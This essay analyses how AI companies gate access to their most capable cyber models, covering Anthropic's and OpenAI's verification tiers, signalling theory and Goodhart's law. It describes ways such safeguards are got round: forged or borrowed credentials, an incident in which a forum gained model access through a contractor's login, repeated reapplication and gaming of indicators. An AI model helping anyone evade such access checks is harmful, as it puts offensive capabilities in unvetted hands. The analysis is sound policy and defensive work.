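# Credentials and Track Records as Gates on Access to Powerful Technology

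## What does an access gate check, and what can it miss?

An access gate is a decision point at which someone grants or refuses an applicant a capability. Governments use gates to control access to classified files, radioactive materials and the faster lanes at airport security. Companies that make synthetic DNA use them for certain orders, and in 2026 the leading AI companies introduced them for their most capable models. The gatekeeper wants to know some fact about the applicant, called the target property, which is usually whether the applicant will misuse the capability. Nobody can observe the target property directly, so gatekeepers rely on indicators, which are observable stand-ins such as a passport, an exam certificate or ten years without a complaint. Many failures at gates occur because the indicators don't match the target property.

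A small penetration testing firm, which clients pay to break into their systems and report the holes, might want to use the AI company Anthropic's strongest models for this work but find that the public versions keep refusing. It can apply for Red Team Access, a tier of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*. The person applying needs a physical passport or similar photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The firm gives its legal name, address and registration number, and if it has no industry accreditation, the registration must be at least a year old. It must also have public information about its services, at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the past twelve months. It attests to a list of internal precautions, including background checks. If Anthropic approves, up to 75 people at the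 firm can use the models with fewer blocks.

### Why there is a gate at all

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) justifies the gate on the grounds that the technology is dual-use, meaning useful for both protection and harm. A security team looking for a flaw to fix and a criminal looking for one to exploit need the same skill from the model. Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, gives an example from biology, a question about which features of a virus's surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher and someone who wants a virus that antibodies miss might both ask it in the same words, so the wording can't be used to tell them apart.

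A company could refuse everyone, and Anthropic's public models come close to this by blocking most cyber work. But refusing everyone also prevents useful work. R&D World reports that Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one release of its Firefox browser with Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic gave only to approved partners. Cloudflare, which runs much of the web's infrastructure, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. OpenAI acknowledges on the help page for its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* that its standard safeguards create high friction for some researchers doing beneficial work. Admitting everyone, however, gives the same bug-finding tool to people who don't intend to report the bugs.

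The model could also judge from the conversation whether the user sounds legitimate. Wybitul objects that the user writes the conversation, and anyone can type that they are a virologist. Facts from outside the chat, such as an ID check, an employer or a government licence, are harder to fake. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) takes a similar position, that risk depends on the user and the level of access as well as on the model. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes the change as a shift from restricting what models can do to verifying who gets to use them. All of this assumes that a refused applicant cannot get the same capability elsewhere.

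### Four properties of an applicant

Calling the firm "trustworthy" would conflate four separate properties. Identity is who the applicant is. Competence is whether the applicant can do the work properly. Authority is whether someone entitled to permit this particular work has done so; for a penetration test, that is the owner of the systems. Intention is whether the applicant means harm now or will later. An applicant can easily have some of these properties without the others. A locksmith may be who she says she is, be good at her job, and have been called to the house by its owner, yet still be cutting a spare key for a burglar.

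Most of Anthropic's list concerns identity, competence and authority. The photo ID, the selfie and the registration number establish identity, and the testers' certificates are evidence of competence. A statement of work or a client reference is weak evidence of authority, since it shows that a past client wanted a test, not that the next target does. Anthropic asks in-house red teams, the staff who attack their own employer's systems as an exercise, for stronger evidence that a person with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Very little on the list concerns intention. The firm describes its planned work and accepts the terms. The program also prohibits any request with stated malicious intent, but this doesn't exclude applicants who conceal their intent.

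A credential, such as a passport, certificate or client letter, is an issuer's statement that a person or organisation has some identity, skill, status or permission. Issuers can vouch only for what they can know. A passport office knows about births and names, and an examining body knows who passed, but no issuer can know what an applicant will want to do next year.

The same gap appears in biology. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) proposes stricter checks for riskier AI tools that make predictions or designs in the life sciences. Anyone may use the least risky tools. At the next level, users must be identifiable and legitimate, for example by having an institutional email address, and above that they must also have a reason to use the tool. For the full version of the riskiest tools, they need a specific project, with grant papers or a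 colleague who can confirm the plans. Each level adds evidence of identity, standing or authority, but a researcher with a grant, a supervisor and a private plan to do harm could pass every check. Carter and Butchello accept that the decisions ultimately depend on good-faith judgement.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes know-your-customer (KYC) checks for anyone who rents enough computing power to train a frontier AI model, and describes them as a means of verifying "the identity and intent of clients". KYC is best known from banking, where banks check a customer's identity and risk before and during service. Under the proposal, the provider verifies the customer's identity, collects documentation of the intended projects, confirms compliance with safety rules and compares names with global watchlists. The documentation is the customer's own account of its intentions,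 and the watchlists cover only people whom somebody already suspects. Both are useful, but neither verifies intent. OpenAI likewise names KYC and identity verification as examples of the clear, objective criteria it wants to use to decide on access, but such criteria can establish identity much more easily than intent.

That leaves the track record, the observed history of an applicant's conduct or results. Anthropic accepts a testing firm's recent credit in the CVE catalogue, a public list of known software flaws. The credit is evidence of skill, and also some evidence of character, because the firm found a flaw and somebody got the chance to fix it. But a track record is evidence of intention only by inference from the past, and the inference can fail. The record contains only what somebody noticed. Earlier temptations may also have been smaller, as when a cashier with years of honest service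 is given access to a bank vault.

People can also behave well out of self-interest. In *Trust and the Performative Construction of Markets*, Beckert describes the game theorists' account of reputation, in which people cooperate because others can see what they do and future dealings depend on it. Someone with only that motive will act like an honest person until a single betrayal is worth more than all their future dealings. Access to a very powerful capability might be the first thing they are offered that is worth that much.

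### Two kinds of error

A gatekeeper makes a false acceptance by admitting an applicant who should have been refused, and a false rejection by refusing one who should have been admitted. The expected number of each depends partly on the base rate, the share of all applicants who would misuse access.

Suppose 1,000 firms apply and 10 of them would misuse the model, a base rate of 1 per cent. The gatekeeper can demand more or less proof. The figures below are invented for illustration.

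| What the gatekeeper demands | False acceptances (of 10 dangerous firms) | False rejections (of 990 harmless firms) |
|---|---|---|
| Business registration | 6 | 20 |
| Registration and two certified testers | 3 | 90 |
| Registration, two certified testers and a recent client reference | 1 | 300 |

Each further demand stops some harmless firms as well as some dangerous ones, because some honest firms are too new to have client references and some dishonest firms have excellent references. Beckert makes the general point that honest people must also show visible signs of honesty to win trust. With the same indicators, a stricter rule therefore reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections, and a laxer rule does the reverse. To reduce both, the gatekeeper needs a better indicator, one that most harmless firms have and most dangerous firms lack.

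The stricter rule, which adds the client reference, keeps out two additional dangerous firms but turns away 210 additional harmless ones, so it is worthwhile only if accepting a dangerous firm does at least 105 times as much damage as rejecting a harmless one. That seems plausible for a model that could help bring down a power grid, but probably not for one that is slightly better than the public version at reading malware. When offenders are this rare, most of the firms that the gate refuses are harmless (300 of the 309 under the strictest rule), which is also a serious problem for security clearances.

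Wybitul describes the same trade-off for single requests, where a system may refuse too much or too little and the provider can adjust how strict verification is. But Wybitul also argues that a gate can avoid this trade-off where a model already refuses everyone, because legitimate users lose nothing by gaining the option to verify themselves, and the provider can make verification strict enough to deter the overwhelming majority of adversaries. This seems right about legitimate users, but the gate still adds some risk from adversaries. A refusal that really held for everyone would produce no false acceptances, and the few adversaries whom strict verification fails to deter are likely to be the most determined.

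The burden on honest users is also easy to understate because it falls unevenly. Wybitul estimates that a crude system demanding verification for every pathogen-related query would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, not far above the roughly 0.5 per cent that one existing safety filter refuses by mistake. But it may affect most of the queries a virologist makes at work.

### Forgery, borrowing and the wrong target

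A gate that asks for evidence can make a false acceptance because the evidence is forged. Forgery here includes both certificates that no issuer issued and properly issued certificates whose contents are untrue. Anthropic guards against it by preferring links to sources that it can check independently, such as a public registry or the issuer's own page; a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Digital signatures can also help, to a limited extent. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (2024), a draft technical standard for digital credentials from the web standards consortium W3C, cautions that verifiability "does not imply the truth of claims encoded therein". (It became a formal W3C Recommendation in May 2025.) For example, a valid signature on a diploma shows that the college issued it but doesn't show whether the student learned anything.

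In borrowing, a person uses a genuine indicator that belongs to someone else, with or without the owner's knowledge. The live selfie guards against this, as does Anthropic's request that the name on each piece of evidence match the applicant's. Both precautions apply only when someone applies. After that, access depends on accounts and passwords, which people share and lose. In April 2026, members of a private online forum gained access to Claude Mythos, reportedly through the credentials of one member who worked for an Anthropic contractor (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

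The hardest case is the wrong target, where the indicator is true and belongs to the applicant, but the applicant is dangerous anyway. The economist Michael Spence's theory of signalling, which Beckert summarises, helps to explain how this happens. A signal separates people who have a quality from people who lack it only if those who have it can get the signal more easily, as when able job-seekers earn a diploma more easily than less able ones. But an exam in offensive security is no harder for a malicious tester than for a well-meaning one of equal skill, so passing it is good evidence of competence but almost no evidence of intention. Making access depend on the exam may weaken it even as evidence of competence, since people then have a reason to train for the certificate alone. This would be an instance of Goodhart's law, the observation that an indicator tends to lose its value as a measure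 once people use it as a target.

When a gate checks for the wrong thing, inspecting documents more closely doesn't help, because the documents are genuine. The gatekeeper can instead look for different evidence or keep monitoring applicants after admitting them. Anthropic, for example, generally requires participants to let it retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, and it can narrow or withdraw access when it sees activity that violates its policies. Identity checks don't reveal what applicants intend, but they discourage those who would mind being caught. Wybitul puts their cost at under two dollars a user and expects them to serve mainly as a deterrent and as a trail for investigators after an incident.

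## How do AI companies decide who gets restricted cyber capabilities?

Anthropic and OpenAI each run a trusted-access programme for cybersecurity, which gives vetted users capabilities withheld from the public. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its strongest model to partners it had chosen, and in October it opened that class of model to applicants who meet published requirements. OpenAI started in February with an automated identity check for individuals and has since added stricter checks for its more permissive models. The two companies' tiers now look similar. The main difference is that Anthropic lists the proof it accepts, while OpenAI mostly lists the factors it considers.

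### From invited partners to open applications

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access...*, reported the launch of Project Glasswing on 7 April. Anthropic picked a group of organisations to use Claude Mythos Preview on their own software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a comparable model. The first group had roughly 50 partners, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including organisations in power, water and healthcare. The partners all had code that could cause serious damage if attacked. Anthropic estimated that, for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

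Anthropic's stated criterion was the number of people who depend on an organisation's software. This measures how much the organisation needs the model, and is only indirect evidence of what it would do with the model. A large water supplier, for example, probably won't break into other people's networks, because it is well known and has a lot to lose. The new partners also had to meet security requirements before they got access, but those requirements guard against theft of that access and have little bearing on how the partners themselves behave.

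In its June announcement, Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers to need the most advanced cyber tools, far more than two hundred organisations. No company can pick that many by hand. Anthropic already took applications through an earlier version of its Cyber Verification Program, but approval relaxed the safeguards only on its Opus and Sonnet models and didn't include Mythos.

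In August Anthropic found a way to spread some of the benefit of Claude Mythos 5's cyber capabilities without vetting many more people. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access to the model and can steer it. Anthropic therefore runs Mythos in the background of Claude Security, a code-scanning product. Customers choose some of their own code to scan and receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes. Because they can't ask Mythos for an attack, Anthropic needs to know much less about them. This doesn't help penetration testers much, though, since their job is often to show that a flaw can be exploited.

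On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing and the older programme into a single Cyber Verification Program with three tiers. According to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026), Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source code had found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated critical or high in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times larger, because only a limited number of partners answered its survey. These numbers are a good argument for admitting more defenders, but they don't measure misuse.

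### Anthropic's three tiers

Every tier includes the same models, up to Claude Mythos 5.2, and the tiers differ in which safeguards Anthropic relaxes. The details below come from Anthropic's help page for applicants.

| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who may apply | User limit | Target review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether a reported flaw is real | Organisations and individuals | None by default | Two days |
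| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration tests, attack tools and exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of high demand |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids and flight software, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

Every tier prohibits some activities, including mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (flooding a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion and election interference. Approved users may still get refusals for work their tier allows. Approval does not affect the safeguards for biology.

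Defense Access is fairly easy to get. Applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and accept the terms, and organisations also attest to some basic account security. Claims Journal described the eligible researchers as those with a record of reported vulnerabilities, but the help page doesn't list such a record as a requirement for individuals. On a Team plan, one approval covers every user in the organisation, so Anthropic checks only the organisation and the person who applied. The organisation vouches for its other users, endorsing them and accepting some responsibility for their conduct.

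Anthropic limits vouching more tightly in the upper tiers. An organisation may add only people from the team named in its application, and in Anthropic's developer console every administrator takes up a seat. If the organisation exceeds its seat limit there, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. By default, approval covers only work on the organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to use the models for clients needs a separate approval for each service, and the client may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed.

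Anthropic and the US government jointly review each organisation that applies for Specialized Access. The applicant must show that it has permission to test critical systems and explain what it can't do with Red Team Access. Running a power grid isn't enough by itself, since Anthropic considers Defense Access suitable for most operators. Glasswing members move into Specialized Access without needing new approval for current models, so the partners Anthropic originally handpicked now have the fewest restrictions.

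Anthropic also refuses some applicants for reasons unrelated to their honesty. An October version of its guidance listed these factors: the nature of the organisation's work, whether Anthropic can verify it, the country and legal environment the organisation operates in, whom the work is ultimately for, and the tier requested. Anthropic could refuse an honest firm because the firm's government might compel it to hand over access. It is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because those firms may pass the capability on. Both concerns are about where the capability could end up, which none of the four properties of the applicant covers.

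Anthropic lets refused applicants reapply after seven days. This helps honest firms that sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest ones more attempts. If each application from a dishonest firm had an independent 10 per cent chance of approval, the firm would have about a 41 per cent chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting in within five attempts. The real chance should be lower if Anthropic compares new applications with old ones.

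Anthropic can monitor what users do after it approves them. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, data from Mythos models is retained for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, although some customers with an existing exemption can keep it.

### What the accepted proofs support

Anthropic has several routes into Red Team Access. A testing firm needs one strong proof in its own name. This can be a recent credit in the CVE catalogue of known flaws, a testing accreditation, full membership of FIRST (an association of incident-response teams), or a listing as a CVE Numbering Authority (an organisation allowed to issue entries in the catalogue). A smaller firm with none of these needs the longer set of documents described earlier. An in-house team must show that its employer has a proper security programme, name its leader and rough size, confirm that each test is authorised, and provide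 one proof of skill. Meeting these requirements doesn't guarantee approval.

The table sorts these proofs by the four properties: identity, competence, authority and intention.

| Proof | Property it supports | Can Anthropic check it independently? |
|---|---|---|
| Photo ID and live selfie | Identity of the person applying | Yes, by comparing the person with the document |
| Business registration at least a year old | Identity of the firm | Yes, in a company registry |
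| Offensive-security certificates | Competence | Yes, where the issuer has a directory |
| Recent CVE credit | Competence, with weak evidence of intention | Yes, in the public catalogue |
| Testing accreditation, FIRST membership or CVE Numbering Authority listing | Identity and competence | Yes, with the body concerned |
| Security certificate or audit of the employer, or a paid bug bounty running for a year | Identity, and competence at protecting the employer's own systems | Usually |
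| Research or conference talks | Competence | Yes, if public |
| Redacted test report | Competence | Hardly, since the applicant supplies it and has removed details |
| Statement of work or client reference | Competence, with weak evidence of past authority | Only if the client confirms it |
| Confirmation that someone approves each test in advance | Authority | No, the applicant's word |
| Background checks on staff | Intention, inferred from the past | No, the applicant's word |
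| Description of planned work | Intention, as the applicant states it | No, the applicant's word |

Anthropic can best check whether an applicant exists and has the right skills. Permission to test is harder to check because it applies to a particular system at a particular time, and teams apply before most of their tests have been arranged. Anthropic therefore asks in-house and government teams to confirm their general practice on permission. It doesn't ask this on the routes for outside testing firms, even though their business is attacking other people's systems. The separate approval for client work partly fills this gap by requiring firms to explain how the service runs and which company officer signs off on it.

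The background check is the requirement most relevant to individual testers' intentions, and Anthropic takes the firm's word that it did one. The firm also attests that its staff use company accounts and devices and that it controls outgoing network traffic. An honest but careless firm might attest to all of this and be wrong.

Anthropic's software enforces some other requirements, so they don't depend on anyone's word. API keys, the long passwords that programs use to reach a model, are easy to copy and leak. In Anthropic's console, a workspace with Red Team Access stays inactive until an administrator turns off API keys. Defense Access will also stop allowing the keys from 15 December 2026. These rules make it harder for an outsider to use an approved firm's access, but they do nothing to stop an approved tester who means harm.

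The checkable proofs may still keep out some people with bad intentions, because they take time and money to obtain. Someone who wants an attack tool next week is unlikely to register a company and wait a year. The effect is strongest against impulsive or poorly funded attackers and much weaker against a criminal group or foreign state that has both.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched its programme as a pilot on 5 February, two months before Glasswing, with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026). Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* describes automated identity verification for individuals and a limited partnership for organisations that wanted more permissive models. In April OpenAI added tiers, the highest of which included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of its main model that refuses less security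 work. Axios reported that OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams.

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (May 2026) sets out three levels of access and gives an example of how their answers differ. OpenAI first asked for a working demonstration of an attack on a published flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites. Standard GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or declined and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, the same model wrote the attack and a deliberately vulnerable practice server. OpenAI then asked for the attack to be tested on a live web address. GPT-5.5 with trusted access declined and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive level, built the live attack and tried it on the practice server.

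The wording of the second request didn't show who owned the web address. The model's answer changed because the account had a different status, and OpenAI relied on the approved user to attack only permitted systems. Permission to attack can differ for each target, but OpenAI had in effect settled most of that question when it approved the account. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes the company's newest cyber model as trained to stay within the scope that researchers set. This training should reduce accidental intrusions into other people's networks, but it doesn't stop a researcher from setting a scope they have no right to.

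Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that by August many defenders were facing high refusal rates across the leading models. OpenAI responded with two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue covers defensive work with OpenAI's general models, and Red adds models trained for security research. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) compared them on an internal set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits. GPT-5.6 Sol, the general model, completed 1.5 per cent of the requests with standard safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which is available with Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

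On this evidence, the decision whether to grant Red matters most for dangerous requests. The test probably understates Blue's value to defenders, because OpenAI built the test from the kinds of request that Blue isn't meant to unlock. A tier can also change a lot while keeping the same name. GPT-5.5-Cyber, the older model in the Red tier, completed only 57.3 per cent of the same requests.

OpenAI has since tightened both tiers. In August it offered Red to approved individuals as well as organisations, but by late November it accepted only organisations, apart from some individuals with exceptional access. Blue still reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol, but it leaves the standard safeguards in place on the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra, where users need Red for more access. GPT-6 Cyber is effectively a third tier, because it requires a further approval on top of Red.

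OpenAI's checks sort by property as follows.

| What OpenAI asks for | Property it supports | How OpenAI checks it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check for individuals | Identity and minimum age of 18 | Verification process |
| "Know Your Business" check for organisations | Identity of the organisation | Through Persona, an identity-verification company |
| Information about the organisation's security capabilities | Competence | Internal review |
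| Agreement to test only systems that the user owns or has permission to test | Authority | The user's word |
| Planned defensive work and acceptance of the abuse policy | Intention, as the applicant states it | The applicant's word, followed by monitoring |
| Hardware security key for individuals | None of the four; it protects the account | Technical check of the key |

OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes internal "eligibility and suitability checks" for organisations after the Persona step. Organisations that want Red must ask their OpenAI account representative. OpenAI says it considers identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security ecosystem. Unlike Anthropic, it doesn't publish a list of accepted certificates or documents. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access, and approved customers may not resell it.

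OpenAI is stricter about how individuals log in. Criminals often steal passwords with a fake login page, and a hardware security key prevents this because it works only with the genuine site. In May OpenAI announced that individuals using its most permissive models would need phishing-resistant login from 1 June, while organisations only had to attest that they had it. In August it extended the hardware-key requirement to every individual in the programme, and it eventually gave existing users until 1 October to comply. OpenAI rejects passkeys stored on a phone or computer and checks the model of the physical key when the user registers it. Someone left without a qualifying key can lose approval and have to verify their identity again. Organisations with Red must now enforce single sign-on, where staff log in through one system that their employer controls. By default, GPT-6 Cyber's API accepts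 requests only from network addresses on an approved list.

All this makes a stolen or resold account less useful. It also gives OpenAI more confidence that the person using the model is the one it approved, but not that the approval was right.

OpenAI has found at least one technical fault in its verification process. It removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and asked their owners to apply again. It hasn't said how many accounts were affected or whether the fault had admitted people who should have failed. In a thread on OpenAI's community forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a support agent told a user that staff couldn't override a failed result, explain it or offer an appeal. The current rules allow another attempt in some cases, but support staff still can't overturn or explain the decision.

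### Choosing partners or publishing the criteria

When OpenAI widened its programme in April, a week after Glasswing began, its researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that "no one should be in the business of picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, Axios reported. He was criticising selection by invitation, which does have security advantages. Attackers can't apply for access, the company can study a few dozen organisations closely, and nobody can tailor evidence to its criteria if it keeps them secret.

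The disadvantages of an invitation list grow with the number of people who need access. The list favours organisations that the company already knows, and the company may never hear of a small firm that protects hospitals. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a firm is missing because of a security concern or because nobody thought of it. Choosing the organisation also doesn't determine who ends up using the model. Members of a private forum gained access to Mythos in April, reportedly through someone at an Anthropic contractor.

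Published criteria let an unknown firm make its case, and a refused firm can see which document it lacks. But a dishonest applicant can also see exactly what to obtain. OpenAI names the factors it considers but not the evidence that satisfies them. This makes it harder for dishonest applicants to prepare, but honest applicants may not know what to fix. The approach also fits poorly with OpenAI's stated preference for clear, objective criteria.

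Both companies now mix the two methods, using standard checks for the lower tiers and leaving more room for judgement at the top. There, Anthropic brings in the US government, and OpenAI approves organisations for GPT-6 Cyber separately. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) states the principle that access should "scale with trust, validation, and safeguards". Leaving more room for judgement at the top is sensible if a false acceptance does far more harm there, but it also makes the highest-stakes decisions the hardest for outsiders to examine.

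Neither company's rules or announcements for these programmes give figures for applications, refusals or removals. Anthropic has published the number of Glasswing partners and the flaws they found, and OpenAI has said how many users it planned to admit. Anthropic has also said that high demand is slowing Red Team reviews, which suggests many applications but doesn't show how many succeed. Without such figures, outsiders can't estimate how often either company turns away honest defenders. Even the companies would struggle to count the applicants they wrongly accepted, since a count of removals would include only the misuse that somebody noticed.

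## Why does an indicator lose its meaning once access depends on it?

A credit in the CVE catalogue is good evidence of skill as long as firms earn credits through their ordinary work. Anthropic now accepts a recent credit as proof for Red Team Access, so firms have a new reason to get one, and the easiest way may not take much skill. If enough firms get credits that way, a credit becomes weaker evidence than it was when Anthropic began accepting it.

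The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of decay in a paper on British monetary policy, which the Reserve Bank of Australia published in 1976. Goodhart's law, in its original wording, is that a statistical pattern "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". According to *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020), the psychologist Donald Campbell had noticed the problem earlier and independently. Campbell's law is that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor".

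Campbell's law therefore covers damage that Goodhart's leaves out. If firms start reporting trivial flaws to collect credits, Goodhart's law implies that the credits will stop predicting skill. Campbell's law also implies that the catalogue will get worse, and everyone who uses it to decide what to patch will have to read through the trivial entries.

### Four ways the link can break

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes both original wordings and criticizes the current use of "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. It distinguishes four, only one of which requires an applicant whose aims conflict with the gatekeeper's.

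Regressional Goodhart comes from measurement error. The indicator equals the target property plus random noise, so a gatekeeper who picks the highest scorers selects partly for luck. Suppose skill and luck contribute equally to the spread of scores in a security exam, and both follow a bell curve. Candidates who score 20 points above the mean will then average only 10 points above it in skill. This happens even if everyone is honest. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, suggests that this form is the easiest to correct, because the gatekeeper can estimate the luck and discount for it.

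Discounting works less well when a few of the errors are enormous. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that if very large errors are common enough compared with very large true values, the indicator and the goal become negatively correlated among the top scorers. This could happen at a gate if most firms described their past work fairly accurately but a few invented spectacular track records. Most of the top applications would then be fabricated, and the gatekeeper would do better to admit firms whose applications were good but not spectacular.

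Extremal Goodhart occurs when a gatekeeper selects applicants outside the range where the indicator worked. Testers with three certificates may well be better than testers with one, but someone with thirty may just spend a lot of time taking exams. The kind of applicant can change too. A company might find that users with a university email address almost never misuse its ordinary model, and then rely on the same evidence for a model that can help design viruses. The new model may attract people who had no reason to use the old one.

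In causal Goodhart, the gatekeeper breaks the link between the indicator and the outcome by intervening on the indicator. Suppose firms with a written security policy have fewer leaks because careful firms tend to write policies. If the gatekeeper sends every applicant a template, all of them will soon have a policy, but the careless firms will be as careless as before.

In adversarial Goodhart, people respond to the indicator for their own ends. One version, the cobra effect, is named after a possibly untrue story that British officials in colonial India paid for dead cobras and some people began breeding them. A gate that rewards people for finding software flaws gives anyone who can create flaws a similar incentive to do so.

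These four sources of error often occur together. Better data and more careful statistics can reduce the errors caused by luck, unusual applicants and the gatekeeper's own mistakes. They help less against adversaries, whose behaviour depends on how much they value access and how hard the indicator is to obtain.

### What a credential has to cost

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, asked how an employer can learn anything from a qualification that any applicant is free to get. He distinguished signals, which applicants can change, from indices, such as age, which they can't. A signal is informative only if good workers can acquire it more easily than bad ones.

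In his example, one group of workers produces 1 and the other produces 2. An amount *y* of education costs the less productive workers *y* and the more productive ones *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least *y\** of education and 1 to everyone else, so meeting the requirement raises a worker's pay by 1. That raise exceeds the cost of the education for the less productive workers only if *y\** is less than 1, and for the more productive ones only if *y\** is less than 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore sorts the workers perfectly, even though education in the example doesn't make anybody more productive. Raising the requirement within that range only increases the cost to the more productive workers.

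In Spence's model, both groups gain the same amount by passing. At an access gate, the gain also varies between applicants, and it may be largest for the people the gatekeeper most wants to keep out. Unwanted applicants stay away only if earning the credential takes more money and effort than access is worth to them. The hypothetical figures below measure the requirement in units of proof, such as a certificate, a client reference or a year in business.

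| Applicant | Value of access | Cost per unit of proof | Gives up above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest professional | $50,000 | $1,000 | 50 units |
| Opportunist | $30,000 | $6,000 | 5 units |
| State-backed team | $5,000,000 | $3,000 | 1,667 units |

Proof costs the professional little, because most of it comes from doing the job. The opportunist starts with nothing, while the state-backed team has skilled staff but has to build a civilian history for them. Any requirement between 5 and 50 units admits the professional and deters the opportunist. The gatekeeper should choose one just above 5, because a higher requirement costs professionals more money without deterring more opportunists.

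But no requirement in this example admits the professional and deters the state-backed team. At 1,667 units, the professional would have to pay about $1.7 million for access worth $50,000. The gatekeeper would need a different kind of proof, one that costs the team over $100,000 a unit, a hundred times what it costs the professional. The cost need not be money, since Spence also counts time and psychological strain as signalling costs. For a team that depends on staying hidden, it might be the risk of exposure.

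The same model can quantify the earlier point that an exam can test skill without testing honesty. Spence notes in a footnote that a signal can be easier to acquire for people with more of one capability, regardless of how much they have of another. Suppose an exam takes a skilled tester 100 hours of preparation and an unskilled one 600, and honesty makes no difference. Of 1,000 potential applicants, half are skilled, and 1 per cent of each half are malicious. If access is worth 300 hours of study to everyone, all 500 skilled people take the exam and the others stay away. The exam sorts people perfectly by skill, but 5 of the 500 who take it are malicious, the same 1 per cent as among all potential applicants.

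The result is worse if access is worth 700 hours of study to the malicious applicants, because the five unskilled ones then study too. Of the 505 certificate holders, 10 are now malicious, or about 2 per cent. The exam has doubled the share of malicious people because it discouraged honest beginners but not dishonest ones.

### Anticipating the response

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) considers the problem from the gatekeeper's side. In its opening example, a school selects pupils by the number of books in their parents' home, because studies have found that this number is highly correlated with success at school. Once parents know this, they can buy books that nobody reads. The school wants a rule that still works after parents have reacted to it.

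The paper treats this as a game with two moves. The gatekeeper publishes a rule *f*, which gives +1 for acceptance and −1 for rejection. An applicant with features *x* can then pay to change them to Δ(*x*), at a cost of *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*)). The applicant chooses the change that maximises this payoff:

*f*(Δ(*x*)) − *c*(*x*, Δ(*x*))

The gatekeeper's payoff is the probability that *f*(Δ(*x*)), its decision on the features the applicant presents, equals *h*(*x*), the correct decision for the applicant's original features. Acceptance raises *f* by 2 over rejection, so an applicant will change their features to get accepted only if the cost of the change is below 2.

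Suppose applicants are scored on a single feature from 0 to 10 and are spread evenly across that range. The gatekeeper wants to admit everyone whose original score is at least 6. Raising a score costs 1 per point, and access is worth 2 to each applicant. If the gatekeeper publishes a threshold of 6, applicants who start between 4 and 6 will pay to reach it. If it publishes a threshold of 8, only applicants who start above 6 will get in, and they are the ones the gatekeeper wants.

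| Published threshold | Applicants who get in | Wrong decisions | Average cost of passing for qualified applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | Those who start above 4 | 20% | 0 |
| 7 | Those who start above 5 | 10% | 0.125 |
| 8 | Those who start above 6 | 0% | 0.5 |
| 9 | Those who start above 7 | 10% | 1.125 |

The calculation is simple here because there is one feature and the cost is regular. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for a wider class of costs, in which the cost of a change is one amount that depends only on the new features minus another that depends only on the old ones, with a minimum of zero. Books fit this pattern, since going from 50 to 100 costs the price of 100 books minus the price of 50. They tested the method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when spammers did only a little gaming and the assumed costs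 were partly wrong. For costs in general, they proved that even coming close to the best rule is computationally hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this hardness result to finding rules that are only locally best, meaning that no small change would improve them. A gatekeeper with many interacting requirements therefore can't expect a general method for finding the right adjustment.

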